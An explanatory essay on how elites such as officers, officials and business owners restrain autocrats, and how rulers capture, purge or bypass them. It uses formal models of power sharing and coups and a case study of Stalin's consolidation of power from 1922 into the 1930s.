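# How Elites Restrain Autocrats, and How Rulers Capture, Purge or Bypass Them

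## What a ruler needs from elites, and how elites can push back

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a government that does not owe its power to fair and reasonably competitive elections. Every autocrat rules through other people, such as commanders, ministers, security chiefs, party officials, relatives and the owners of large firms. *The Politics of Dictatorship* (Frantz and Ezrow 2011) starts from the premise that a modern state is too complicated for one person to run, so the ruler has to give others some authority, and with it a little power over the ruler's fate.

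An *elite* is a person whose control of force, administration, information, money or legitimacy makes their cooperation valuable to a ruler. A *ruling coalition* is the group of elites whose combined support keeps a ruler in office. The political scientist Milan Svolik adapted the term from Soviet politics in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, which opens with the example of Syria. Bashar al-Asad had trained as an eye doctor and had no political career until his elder brother died in 1994. When he became president in 2000, his power depended almost entirely on a coalition that his father had put together for him from old comrades-in-arms, business elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party.

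### The five things elites supply

Rulers need armed force to stay in power, and this is clearest when they lose it. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to clear the streets. As the protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force against the population. Within three days, as Svolik recounts, Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial.

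A ruler's decree has no effect until officials carry it out. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, describe why this is difficult in dictatorships whose ruling party once won a fair election, such as Hugo Chávez's in Venezuela. These parties hand out jobs to win support from people with very different interests, so their staff tend to be undisciplined. Local officials change decisions from the top to benefit themselves, or do not implement them.

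Rulers also depend on subordinates for information, especially about threats. In Niger, where soldiers took power in 2023, a junior officer confronted a senior member of the junta in 2025 over how it was fighting jihadist insurgents and what its troops lacked, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). A ruler far from the front needs such information, and few people are in a position to provide it.

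Rulers get money from taxes and state firms, but also from private owners who invest, lend and employ people. This is presumably why the Syrian coalition of 2000 included business elites as well as officers and party men.

Legitimacy, the general acceptance that someone has the right to rule, is harder to pin down. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) describes a fairly clear example from Kazakhstan. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned the presidency in 2019 after 29 years and endorsed Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, which helped Tokayev win a snap election as the ruling party's candidate. Nazarbayev kept real influence as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, amid mass protests, Tokayev forced him out of that post, and the Kazakh elite hurried to declare their loyalty to Tokayev, which helped confirm that Nazarbayev no longer mattered.

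### Political, military and economic elites

Political elites hold positions in the party, the government or a ruling family. Military elites command soldiers, police or secret services. Economic elites own or run firms, banks, land or mines. Some people belong to more than one group, but the groups' sources of leverage differ enough to consider separately.

A general can move troops overnight. Officials resist more slowly, by losing files, asking for clarification or sending a policy back for more consultation. A minister with a seat on a ruling body can also argue and vote there. A business owner can withhold investment or move capital abroad, though the damage may take months to reach the ruler. An owner whose wealth is a mine or a refinery cannot move it.

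Frantz and Ezrow argue that elites are stronger against a ruler when they control troops and weapons, and when they belong to a common organisation, such as an army or a party, that lets them bargain as a group. They therefore expect military dictators to be the easiest to unseat, followed by heads of single-party regimes. The hardest to unseat should be rulers under *personalist rule*, in which one person controls appointments, policy and the security forces without an effective check from elites. Business owners usually have neither troops nor an organisation that could hold them together under pressure, which suggests that wealth alone is a weak basis for resisting a dictator.

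Officers have less leverage over a ruler if their troops may not obey them. Geddes and her co-authors point out that a military ruler has reason to consult his fellow officers only if they can both threaten to depose him and promise to support him when he listens. In a factionalised or undisciplined army, the generals cannot keep that promise because their juniors may mutiny anyway. Something like this happened in Niger in 2025, when soldiers at the Termit garrison mutinied over living conditions and supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

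### Formal and informal limits

*Restraint* means that elites stop, change or punish a ruler's action by refusing to cooperate, bargaining or threatening to remove the ruler. Formal limits are written rules and official bodies meant to make restraint routine, such as term limits, a fixed order of succession, a ruling council or a cabinet with real powers.

Meng, in *Constraining Dictatorship*, reports that between 1946 and 2008 autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time and a legislature 85 per cent of the time, and that 93 per cent of autocracies had a constitution. Because these institutions are so common, the presence of a party or parliament explains very little. Meng compares Tanzania and Guinea, two single-party states that looked much alike after independence. In Tanzania under Julius Nyerere, the constitution came to include term limits and named the vice-president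 as successor if the president died. Nyerere kept the senior cabinet posts filled and retired in 1985, and the same party still rules. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré governed with no term limits and no clear rule of succession. When he died in 1984, the army seized power before anyone could settle on an heir, and the party, the assembly and the constitution all came to an end.

Meng argues that a rule restrains a ruler only when it shifts actual power to somebody else. A vice-president or defence minister who stays in post gains resources and followers, and other elites can unite behind that person if the ruler breaks his promises. Meng's term *power sharing* means a division of benefits that also gives elites the means to punish the ruler for breaking a promise. The argument is persuasive, but two countries are too few to show which way causation runs. Nyerere's colleagues may have obtained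 their rules because they were already strong.

Term limits have a mixed record. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie on leaders of all kinds who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get round the limit, and about half of those failed. Autocrats who succeed tend to stay in power for years. Of thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, twelve lasted at least another decade or died in office.

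Elites can limit a ruler informally, without a written rule. They can refuse an order, as the Romanian army did, or comply so slowly that the order lapses. They can also bargain in private, and may back their demands with the threat of a *coup*, an illegal attempt by people inside the state, often soldiers, to remove the ruler. In Thailand in 1977, elites who disliked Prime Minister Tanin Kraivixien's economic policies forced him to resign.

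Formal limits on a ruler often depend on informal ones. Nigeria's military ruler Yakubu Gowon was supposed to govern with a Supreme Military Council. No court could have made him consult it, but his colleagues overthrew him in 1975, partly because he had stopped doing so. Informal restraint is also much harder to study, because small groups in dictatorships tend to make decisions in private and leave cabinets and legislatures to ratify them, so a successful bargain may leave no record.

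### How rulers respond

One way rulers weaken elites is *capture*, which means making them dependent through money, appointments, blackmail or fear, so that they keep their posts but lose their independence. Frantz and Ezrow find this pattern in personalist dictatorships, where the ruler chooses his own coalition and its members compete for his favour. But people who owe everything to the ruler avoid telling him what he does not want to hear, and rulers who choose advisers because they pose no threat get less competent ones.

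A *purge* removes a significant number of elites from power, with or without violence. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo for about three decades, decided every appointment himself and purged elites at will. Not every ruler can do this. In East Germany, Walter Ulbricht tried to strengthen his position by expelling people from the party, but other party members limited how far he got.

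A *reshuffle* moves officials between posts without expelling them from the ruling coalition. It is milder than a purge but can serve a similar purpose, since an official who keeps moving has little time to build a following. Touré's defence ministers in Guinea lasted less than three years on average, and he had no defence minister for more than half of his rule.

*Bypassing* elites means leaving them in place but moving their functions to people or organisations that answer to the ruler. Guinea's National Assembly met twice a year, as its rules required, but Touré made most laws by decree and the deputies endorsed them. Soldiers are harder to bypass than legislators, and a ruler who finds a substitute for them may come to depend on whoever provides it. According to allAfrica (2026), Russia said its Africa Corps had helped loyal troops repel soldiers who tried to overthrow Niger's ruler,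 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, on 29 August 2026. If so, Tchiani survived partly because of forces that take their orders from Moscow.

### How dictators lose power

The best-known evidence that elites are dangerous to rulers is Svolik's count of 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by non-constitutional means. He could not clearly establish how thirteen of them fell. The other 303 divide as follows.

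| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here are members of the ruler's inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus. They remain the largest group when Svolik excludes leaders who lasted less than a year and might have been unusually weak.

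Svolik's 68 per cent is a share of forced exits, not of all exits, so it is wrong to shorten the finding to "two thirds of dictators fall to insiders", as people often do. He excluded natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and regular votes by a ruling body, because in those cases the ruler may have consented to go. He also covered only dictators, not elected leaders who erode a democracy from within. Corrales and Stokes (2026) found in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* that most of those elected leaders do leave office, chiefly because they lose an election or reach a term limit.

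The same event can count as a coup in one dataset but not in another because researchers define the word differently. Svolik labels all 205 insider removals coups, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964. Geddes and her co-authors use the word only for overthrows by members of the military. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a widely used list of coups, include attempts by civilian elites within the state but require any attempt to be illegal and overt. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

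A list of fallen leaders also leaves out failed attempts to remove a leader. Meng, using Powell and Thyne's data, reports 236 successful coups and 235 failed ones in dictatorships between 1950 and 2014. Assigning each exit a single cause hides how causes combine. Svolik presents Ceaușescu as a ruler overthrown by the masses, but he fell partly because the army refused to keep using force.

The pattern changed after the Cold War. In the 1960s and 1970s, almost half of all autocrats who lost office did so through a military coup, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. In the decade up to 2012, fewer than a tenth did. Over roughly the same period, the share leaving amid revolt rose from 4 to 12 per cent. These are shares of all exits, including deaths and elections, so they are not directly comparable with Svolik's 68 per cent. Coups declined partly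 because military regimes, where coups are the normal way to change leaders, became much rarer. Western governments also began to suspend aid after coups against elected governments, which made seizing power less rewarding.

Rulers who have lasted twenty years or more seldom fall to a coup. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's later data, which cover 1992 to 2019 and exclude monarchies, 31 per cent of such leaders died in office, revolts ousted 24 per cent and coups only 10 per cent. Some of this pattern reflects survivorship, because leaders who reach twenty years are those whom earlier plotters failed to remove or never dared to challenge. Elites also play a part in revolts. Visible splits among them often encourage people to protest, and when a revolt ousts a ruler, the security forces have usually declined to protect him or stepped in to remove him.

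Coups have become more common again since 2020, mostly in Africa. The Noon Post, using Powell and Thyne's data, reported that successful coups averaged about one a year worldwide in the decade before 2021, then rose to five in 2021. It counted at least ten successful attempts and seven failed ones from 2020 onwards. Not all of the leaders targeted were autocrats. Mohamed Bazoum, whom Tchiani overthrew in Niger in 2023, had won an election.

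### Whose interests elites serve

Elites restrain rulers to protect their own positions, budgets, fortunes and lives. The public sometimes gains too, as when soldiers refuse to shoot, but elites may also restrain a ruler for being too accommodating. The Argentine junta removed its own leader, Roberto Viola, in 1981 because he had opened a dialogue with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet.

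*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) distinguishes cases in which a fallen autocrat is replaced by an elected government, by another member of the same ruling group, or by a new group that sets up its own dictatorship. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that between 1950 and 2012 democracy followed 45 per cent of the revolts that toppled an autocrat and only 10 per cent of successful coups. This gap does not prove that the manner of removal caused the outcome, since countries prone to coups also differ in other ways from countries prone to mass revolt. But it is consistent with the motives of officers who take power for themselves, since they have little reason to hand it to voters.

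The army seized power in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025. A year later, Ndong (2026) reported in *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir* that the junta had postponed the promised elections indefinitely and was stepping up repression. In Niger, Tchiani had justified his coup by citing the elected government's failure to contain the insurgents. Three years later, the violence was worse, political parties no longer existed, and he had extended his rule to at least 2030.

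## Why the threat of removal works, and why it often fails

A minister or general whom the ruler has cheated cannot sue him, because no court in an autocracy can reliably overrule the ruler. The heaviest penalty elites can impose is removal, but it is a crude one. Plotters who fail may be killed, and few people will take that risk over a small offence. Much of the formal theory of dictatorship starts from this difficulty.

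### How a ruler takes power by stealth

Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, treats the ruler and his coalition as players in a repeated game who begin with an agreed division of power. In each round the ruler can keep to the agreement or secretly take more than his share, for example by placing his own people in a ministry that an ally is supposed to run. His allies see only imperfect signs of what he has done. A new guard regiment might be an ordinary precaution or a preparation for arresting them.

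The allies then choose whether to attempt a coup. They replace the ruler if it succeeds, and he punishes them if it fails. If they don't attempt one and he really has taken more power, he enters the next round stronger, and a later coup is less likely to succeed.

It would be reckless for a ruler's allies to rebel at every suspicious sign, and they would sometimes bring down a ruler who had kept his word, but if they wait for proof, he may become too powerful to remove. Because the allies will let some real power grabs pass, the ruler has a reason to attempt them. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, attribute his success to two problems together: the allies cannot see clearly what he does, and he cannot bind himself to stop.

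Allies can credibly threaten to remove the ruler in a *contested autocracy*, but not in an *established autocracy*, where he has accumulated too much power. A ruler moves from the first to the second through a series of power grabs that his allies overlook, tolerate or fail to reverse, as Stalin did between 1922 and the late 1930s. This can happen without any change in the law or his title, so the allies may discover it only when they try to object. Coups against rulers who have lasted two decades are rare, which is consistent with this argument, but it could also be because rulers who were hard to remove from the start are more likely to last that long.

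### A worked example

A short calculation shows why small grabs are harder to stop than large ones. It is an illustration and not Svolik's own model.

Suppose an official's position is worth 10 to him, and the ruler attempts a power grab that would reduce its value to *s*. A successful revolt restores the value to 10, while a failed one leaves the official at −20 because he goes to prison or worse. If *p* is the chance of success, revolt is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average, or 30*p* − 20. The official does better by revolting only if this exceeds *s*, which requires *p* to be greater than (*s* + 20)/30.

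Suppose a revolt has a 0.9 chance of success. If the ruler tries to cut the official's position from 10 to 6 in one step, the official would revolt, because revolting is better for him than accepting the cut at any chance of success above 26/30, or about 0.867. A ruler who knows this leaves him alone.

Now suppose the ruler takes 1 at a time. Each completed grab also lowers the chance of a successful revolt by 0.03, because it gives the ruler a post or regiment the plotters would have needed.

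| Grab | Value of the position | Chance needed for revolt to pay | Actual chance | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 9 | 0.967 | 0.90 | No |
| 2 | 9 to 8 | 0.933 | 0.87 | No |
| 3 | 8 to 7 | 0.900 | 0.84 | No |
| 4 | 7 to 6 | 0.867 | 0.81 | No |

After four small grabs the official has 6, the same as after the single large grab, but at no point was it worth revolting. This remains true through the tenth grab, which leaves him with nothing. Revolt would then need a 0.667 chance of success to be worthwhile, and the actual chance is 0.63.

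The result depends on how quickly a revolt's chance of success falls. If it stayed at 0.9, revolt would become worthwhile at the fourth grab. If it fell by 0.02 each time, revolt would become worthwhile at the seventh. The ruler can complete all ten grabs without provoking a revolt only if each one lowers the chance of success by more than about 0.026. So a ruler who takes only money should eventually provoke resistance, whereas one who takes troops, appointments or information makes resistance less likely to succeed each time. Replacing soldiers with machines could have the same effect.

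The example also assumes that the official judges each grab separately. If he knew that all ten were coming, he would revolt at once, because his 0.9 chance of success is far above the 0.667 he needs when the alternative is ending with nothing. He waits because the ruler might stop. Suppose the ruler will either stop after one grab or go on to take everything. Revolting at once is worth 7 on average. Waiting is worth 9 if the ruler stops and 6.1 if he doesn't, since the official can still revolt at the second grab with a 0.87 chance of success. Waiting is therefore better if the official sees more than about a 31 per cent chance that the ruler will stop, so the ruler has good reason to present each grab as the last.

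### Finding out who else would act

A chance of 0.9 depends on other people joining in. Elites often face a *coordination problem*, in which each would act against the ruler if enough others did, but none can safely find out who would. A general who sounds out a colleague risks being reported to the ruler in return for a reward. Even when elites trust one another, each may prefer that somebody else take the risk, and some could gain a job if a colleague is removed.

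Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model a rebellion that succeeds only if a large enough share of the ruler's allies defects to a challenger. If every ally knew exactly what the challenger was offering, then over a wide range of offers two outcomes would be possible. All would rebel because they expected the others to, or all would stay loyal for the same reason. Boix and Svolik assume instead that each ally has a slightly different private impression of the offer, since people discuss such things in secret. This assumption yields a single prediction. An ally defects if the offer looks better than

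*ρ*\* × (*b* + *r*),

where *b* is what the ruler pays him, *r* is the punishment for joining a failed rebellion and *ρ*\* is the share of allies who must defect for the rebellion to succeed. A ruler can therefore raise the bar with either generosity or fear.

The share of allies who must defect to remove a ruler, *ρ*\*, grows with the power he controls personally, so he can become harder to remove even if his allies are no more loyal. Suppose a ruler needs 60 per cent of all the power in the country to stay in office. By Boix and Svolik's formula, a ruler who controls 10 per cent himself falls if two fifths of his allies defect, while one who controls 30 per cent falls only if two thirds do.

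### What councils and parties add

Boix and Svolik then ask why a ruler would accept a council or a party that lets his allies watch him. In their model, only the ruler knows whether the government had a good year or a bad one, so he can cheat his allies by pretending that a good year was bad. Allies who cannot check his claims have to treat every missed payment as a possible betrayal and listen to challengers, so even an honest ruler may fall in a real crisis.

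A council that reviews spending and discusses major policies lets elites check whether the ruler is keeping the bargain. They can then threaten rebellion only over real violations, which makes the bargain worth more to both sides and gives the ruler a stronger reason to keep it. Formal rules also help, because everyone notices when a ruler stops calling required meetings.

In its first four decades of independence, Mexico had more than 50 presidents, about one every nine months. After politicians founded a national ruling party in 1929, presidents came to hand over power peacefully every six years. Much else changed in Mexico after the revolution, so we can't attribute all of this stability to the party.

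A council does little to restrain a ruler who is strong enough to ignore it. The formal rules of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body, stayed much the same while Stalin chose whom to consult and when. From 1950 to 1952, as his health declined and he spent more time away from Moscow, his colleagues held about 40 formal meetings a year without him, with agendas and committees. Boix and Svolik read this as evidence that working institutions depend on a fairly even balance of power.

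The economist Roger Myerson gives councils a different role, which Gehlbach and colleagues explain with a simple model. Two notables must defend the ruler against two successive challenges, and he is supposed to pay them in between. Suppose each defence costs a notable 3, and the ruler's final survival is worth 4 to each notable and 5 to the ruler. Two defences cost 6, so each notable needs a payment of 2. If the ruler pays both, he is left with 1. If he secretly cheats one, he saves 2 but faces the second challenge with a single defender. If he then has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, he can expect 3.5 minus the 2 he paid, or 1.5, so he cheats. The notables foresee this and do not defend him even against the first challenge.

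If both notables sit on a council and can see both payments, the ruler would lose the support of both by cheating one, so he pays them and survives. With these numbers, the council helps only if his chance of surviving with one defender is between 60 and 75 per cent. Below that range he would not dare to cheat even without a council, and above it each notable would defend him even if he had cheated the other.

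Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations of this kind decide whether real rebellions happen, because participants stand to lose so much. They put more weight on who holds power and what each side can offer. If Myerson is right, though, closing a council could endanger elites even when they keep their troops and budgets, because they lose the means of responding together.

### Sharing spoils is not sharing power

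Ministers in dictatorships often receive cars, houses and control over contracts. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) calls this a pure spoils transfer rather than power sharing if the recipients cannot punish the ruler for taking it all back.

Institutions can supply those means. After 1688 the English Parliament granted the Crown money for one year at a time, and the old budget lapsed if the two sides could not agree on a new one, so the king had to keep returning to Parliament. This works only where a ruler who ignores the institution suffers for it. In Sudan in 2019 the army promised elections within 39 months, and nothing prevented it from breaking the promise. But a ruler who expects institutions to be strong fears that a small concession will grow into a large one.

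Where institutions are weak, elites need armed force of their own to hold a ruler to his promises. A ruler can appoint someone else as defence minister or let former rebels keep their weapons. These steps make his promises more believable because the other side can defend its share, but they also give it the means to overthrow him. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) gives the example of Chad, where a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties. The defence minister turned his troops on the government and had won by 1982.

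Meng and colleagues conclude that a calculating ruler shares power only under three conditions. One is that the other side can credibly hurt him if he refuses. Revolt is the obvious way to do this, but leaving can also hurt him. Medieval monarchs gave towns charters and seats in parliaments partly because merchants could hide their wealth from tax collectors. Business owners with mobile assets may therefore be able to bargain with a ruler they could never depose.

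The people who receive a share of power must also be willing to leave the ruler in power. *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* (2020) gives the example of Angola at independence, where the faction in control knew that excluding its rivals would almost certainly mean continued rebellion, but including them in government risked a coup, which was the more immediate danger. Scholars disagree about how common this problem is. In his work on Africa, Philip Roessler assumes that rulers' promises remain weak even after they bring rivals in, so sharing power leads to conflict. Meng assumes that a secure post gives a rival a believable claim on future benefits, so sharing power brings stability. Paine's earlier research suggests that rulers' promises were usually weaker in countries that had contained large precolonial states.

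Finally, the ruler must prefer the deal to the alternative. Paine argues that a ruler may knowingly provoke a revolt because he would rather fight from a strong position now than bargain from a weak one for the rest of his rule. His rivals might promise not to exploit their new strength, but neither side has much reason to believe the other's promises. Many other theorists assume that autocrats put survival above everything else.

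These ideas are hard to test. When a deal holds, nobody rebels, and an observer cannot easily tell whether the ruler keeps to it because he fears his colleagues or because he has become used to the rules.

### Loyalty from people who are easy to replace

A well-known rival theory, the selectorate theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, explains loyalty without giving elites any means of enforcement. The *selectorate* is everyone from whom a leader could draw supporters, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support he needs to stay in power. Gehlbach and colleagues set out a simple version of the theory.

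Suppose a government has 100 million to spend, and the leader needs ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000. A challenger could promise 10 million to each of ten defectors. Once in office, though, he might replace them with people he likes better, and each defector has only a one in a hundred chance of keeping a place. The promise is therefore worth 100,000 on average. The leader can match it for all ten supporters and keep 99 million. If the selectorate had only 20 people, a defector's chance would be one in two. The leader would have to pay each supporter 5 million and could keep only 50 million.

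Rulers can keep supporters loyal with smaller rewards when many others could replace them. This helps explain how personalist rulers can treat even their inner circle badly and stay in power.

Meng and colleagues object that members of a winning coalition gain no lasting hold on the ruler, because the rewards he gives them in one round don't help them stop him from dropping them in the next. Selectorate theory therefore explains what a ruler must give elites to capture them better than it explains how elites restrain him. It also takes the sizes of the winning coalition and the selectorate as given, whereas Svolik's model is about how a ruler comes to need fewer people.

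### Why allies hesitate to eliminate one another

Elites may also leave a ruler in place because they fear what their fellow plotters would do next. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) summarises a model of this fear by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin. In the model, each person has some power, any group with more power than the rest can eliminate them, and nobody can promise to stop there.

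Suppose three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The two weaker ones could together eliminate the strongest, but the person with 4 would then eliminate the person with 3. The weakest therefore refuses to take part, and all three survive. If a fourth person with a power of 10 joins them, the original three eliminate the newcomer, because they have a combined power of 12 and know that they won't eliminate one another afterwards.

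If a fifth person with 20 joins, the whole group is stable again. The other four have 22 between them and could remove him, but the one with 10 would be removed next, so he refuses to take part. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare the person with 20 to Stalin and the one with 10 to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief. Beria was fairly safe while Stalin lived, but the other Soviet leaders eliminated him within months of Stalin's death in 1953.

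The model matches events closely, but the authors chose its numbers knowing the outcome. Nobody can measure power this precisely in advance, and real elites may misjudge who would be next. The model is most useful for its account of a dictator's second-in-command, who may have the most to lose if the dictator falls.

### Loyalty and competence

A ruler can also reduce the danger by choosing less able subordinates. Egorov and Sonin's explanation is that capable ministers are better at judging whether a plot will succeed. When a capable minister thinks a plot is strong, he is probably right, so he can join it at little risk. Joining is riskier for a poor judge, who cannot be sure which side will win.

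In their model, a minister who believes a plot is strong will betray the ruler for any bribe above

*c* × (1 − *λ*) × *θ*/(1 − *θ*),

where *c* is the punishment if the plot fails, *θ* is the share of plots that are weak and *λ* is the minister's chance of recognising a weak one. Suppose half of all plots are weak and the punishment is 20. A minister who recognises weak plots 20 per cent of the time will want a bribe of more than 16. One who recognises them 90 per cent of the time will betray the ruler for anything above 2. The ruler cannot solve this by threatening worse punishment for successful traitors, since he will not be there to carry it out.

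Choosing ministers for loyalty over competence leads to bad government, because an incompetent minister raises false alarms and misses real problems. In a related model by Egorov and Sonin, repression and poor decisions can reinforce each other. Repression reduces the immediate threat, but it also gives the ruler more to lose if he falls, so he puts still more weight on loyalty.

Evidence from China supports part of this. According to research that Egorov and Sonin cite, the purges of the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, removed the most competent members of the elite, and mediocre people replaced them. Findings on the period after Mao Zedong's death are mixed. One team found that the party avoided this trade-off by rotating officials and promoting them through the ranks, while another found that nepotism strongly influenced promotions at the very top. The trade-off is probably real,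 but a strong party seems able to reduce it.

### Who guards the ruler

This trade-off is most dangerous in the armed forces. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. A ruler who weakens the army makes a coup harder but leaves himself exposed to rebels, foreign enemies and crowds. If he relies on the army to put down protests, he gives the generals a reason to demand more money and autonomy.

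Many rulers respond by *counterbalancing*, or splitting armed force among rival organisations so that no single one can easily seize power. A ruler might set up a presidential guard or a party militia, with its own commander and weapons, alongside the regular army. Plotters in the army must then win over or defeat the second force, and every extra person they approach might report them. In the worked example, a guard that lowered the chance of a successful revolt from 0.9 to 0.8 would let the ruler reduce the official's position from 10 to 6 in one step.

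Counterbalancing is likely to make a ruler's forces cooperate badly in a war, because they exist to watch each other. Starting to counterbalance may also bring on the coup the ruler wanted to prevent, because the army can see that a new guard is being formed, and its best moment to act is before that guard has been trained and armed.

A ruler's best response to the threat of removal depends partly on the army he faces. Geddes argues in *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) that a ruler with a professional army, whose commanders can keep their promises and carry out their threats, does best to accept institutions that make him consult the officer corps. If commanders do not control their own troops, he has more reason to look for protection elsewhere.

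Governments founded by victorious rebels seem to escape the dilemma more often. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that a rebel leader in a long war must delegate real control to his commanders or lose. By the time they take the capital, he and his commanders have relied on each other's promises for years, so he can leave them in charge of troops with less fear of a coup.

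## Stalin and the Soviet leadership, 1922 to 1938

The Bolsheviks, the communist party that took power in Russia in 1917, came close to this pattern. Their leaders won a civil war together, and in 1922 they governed through committees. A party congress elected the Central Committee, which elected the Politburo's seven full members. By the end of 1938 Joseph Stalin was the only one of the seven still in power. Vladimir Lenin had died of natural causes, Leon Trotsky was in exile and Mikhail Tomsky had killed himself. Stalin had ordered the execution of the other three, Lev Kamenev, Grigory Zinoviev and Alexei Rykov.

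### Control of appointments

In April 1922 the Central Committee, with Lenin present, unanimously accepted Kamenev's proposal to make Stalin General Secretary. The job looked administrative, since the Secretariat collected reports from the provinces and assigned party members to posts. Podsheldolkin (1991), in *The Origins of the Stalinist Bureaucracy*, used party archives to show how quickly the office grew while Lenin was recovering from a stroke. During 1922 instructors from the centre inspected more than two thirds of the regional party organisations, which almost always accepted their main proposals. Of the 191 people who served as provincial secretaries between the summer of 1922 and the autumn of 1923, only 97 had been elected, and the centre had recommended or appointed the rest.

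The Secretariat also controlled privileges. Under a pay scale of July 1922, a Central Committee member earned 43 roubles a month, when the average wage was under 7. Senior officials received free housing and 12 kilos of meat a month, and the Secretariat decided case by case who could convalesce abroad at the party's expense. An official who opposed Stalin therefore risked losing these privileges as well as his job.

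Historians often describe a "circular flow of power", in which Stalin gave provincial secretaries secure posts and they voted for him at congresses. Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, reports that archival evidence has strengthened doubts about this account, because Stalin could not be sure that officials were personally loyal or would carry out his will. Rees, in *Leaders and Their Institutions*, also thinks historians may have exaggerated the Secretariat's role. He describes Stalin as the insiders' favourite to succeed Lenin, known as a hard worker and a skilled political fighter. Appointments probably still mattered, since even a provincial secretary who was not devoted to Stalin could see that Stalin controlled his next post.

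### Lenin's advice to remove him

In December 1922 Lenin dictated notes, later known as *Lenin's Testament*, on six leading Bolsheviks: Stalin, Trotsky, Zinoviev, Kamenev, Nikolai Bukharin and Georgy Pyatakov. He warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power. In a postscript he called Stalin too rude for the office of General Secretary and asked his comrades to find a way to remove him. Lenin had the authority to push for this himself, but another stroke in March 1923 ended his political career. He died in January 1924.

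Historians disagree about Lenin's late dictations. David-Fox (2016) compares the views of two Stalin biographers in *The Leader and the System*. Stephen Kotkin suspects that Lenin's wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, and his secretaries concocted parts of them. Oleg Khlevniuk is certain that Lenin moved against Stalin, but thinks he was rebalancing the leadership and probably did not mean to drive Stalin out of it. Khlevniuk's case looks stronger, because no leading Bolshevik challenged the text in the 1920s, and Stalin himself admitted in a 1927 speech (reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive) that Lenin had suggested replacing him.

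Krupskaya wanted the party to hear Lenin's advice about Stalin at its congress in May 1924. According to an introduction to *Lenin's Testament* (1934), the compromise was to read the text aloud to selected senior members, including Stalin, and forbid note-taking. The people best able to remove Stalin therefore knew what Lenin had advised. Zinoviev and Kamenev argued for keeping him because they wanted his help against Trotsky, who headed the Red Army and seemed to them the likelier dictator. Lenin had criticised them too, so they had little to gain from publicising the text.

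### One alliance after another

Between 1923 and 1925, Trotsky complained repeatedly that Stalin and his allies were settling key decisions before the Politburo met. He controlled the army until January 1925 but never tried to use it against the party, and he told the 1924 congress that nobody could be right against the party. The party's 1921 ban on factions also made it harder for Stalin's opponents to coordinate. Canvassing colleagues before a vote was dangerous because even looking for allies was an offence.

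Zinoviev and Kamenev broke with Stalin in 1925. They understood how his political machine worked because they had helped him build it, and Kamenev told the party congress that December that the Secretariat had risen above the Politburo. To win, they needed the support of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, who preferred Stalin because he then supported their policy of letting peasants sell grain on the market. Trotsky, whom Zinoviev and Kamenev had spent two years attacking, stayed out of the fight. By the time he joined forces with them in 1926, Zinoviev had lost his base in the Leningrad party. The party expelled Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev at the end of 1927.

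In 1928 Stalin turned against the grain market and Bukharin. Bukharin's allies Rykov and Tomsky headed the government and the trade unions, so the group still had offices from which to resist. In July Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev, compared Stalin to Genghis Khan and tried to find out who might join him. Kamenev's notes leaked, and Stalin used them as proof of factional plotting. According to Rees, Stalin also strengthened his position in the Politburo by giving casting votes to officials of the party's disciplinary commission. Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in 1929, and a year later Rykov lost the premiership to Stalin's close ally Vyacheslav Molotov.

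At each of these points, Stalin's allies could have stopped him by joining his opponents, but they expected to gain from the opponents' defeat or feared the opponents more than they feared him. Svolik's model describes this kind of gradual encroachment, although Stalin did much of it openly and with his colleagues' votes.

### The Politburo in the early 1930s

For decades many historians believed that a moderate faction in the Politburo still restrained Stalin after 1930. According to one account, apparently from the émigré historian Boris Nicolaevsky, the Politburo blocked Stalin's demand in 1932 to execute Martemyan Ryutin, a party official who had written a long denunciation of Stalin. According to another, delegates to the 1934 party congress canvassed opinion on replacing Stalin with Sergei Kirov, the party chief in Leningrad. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *All Stalin's Men*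 describes a similar tradition that Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the head of heavy industry, was a moderating influence.

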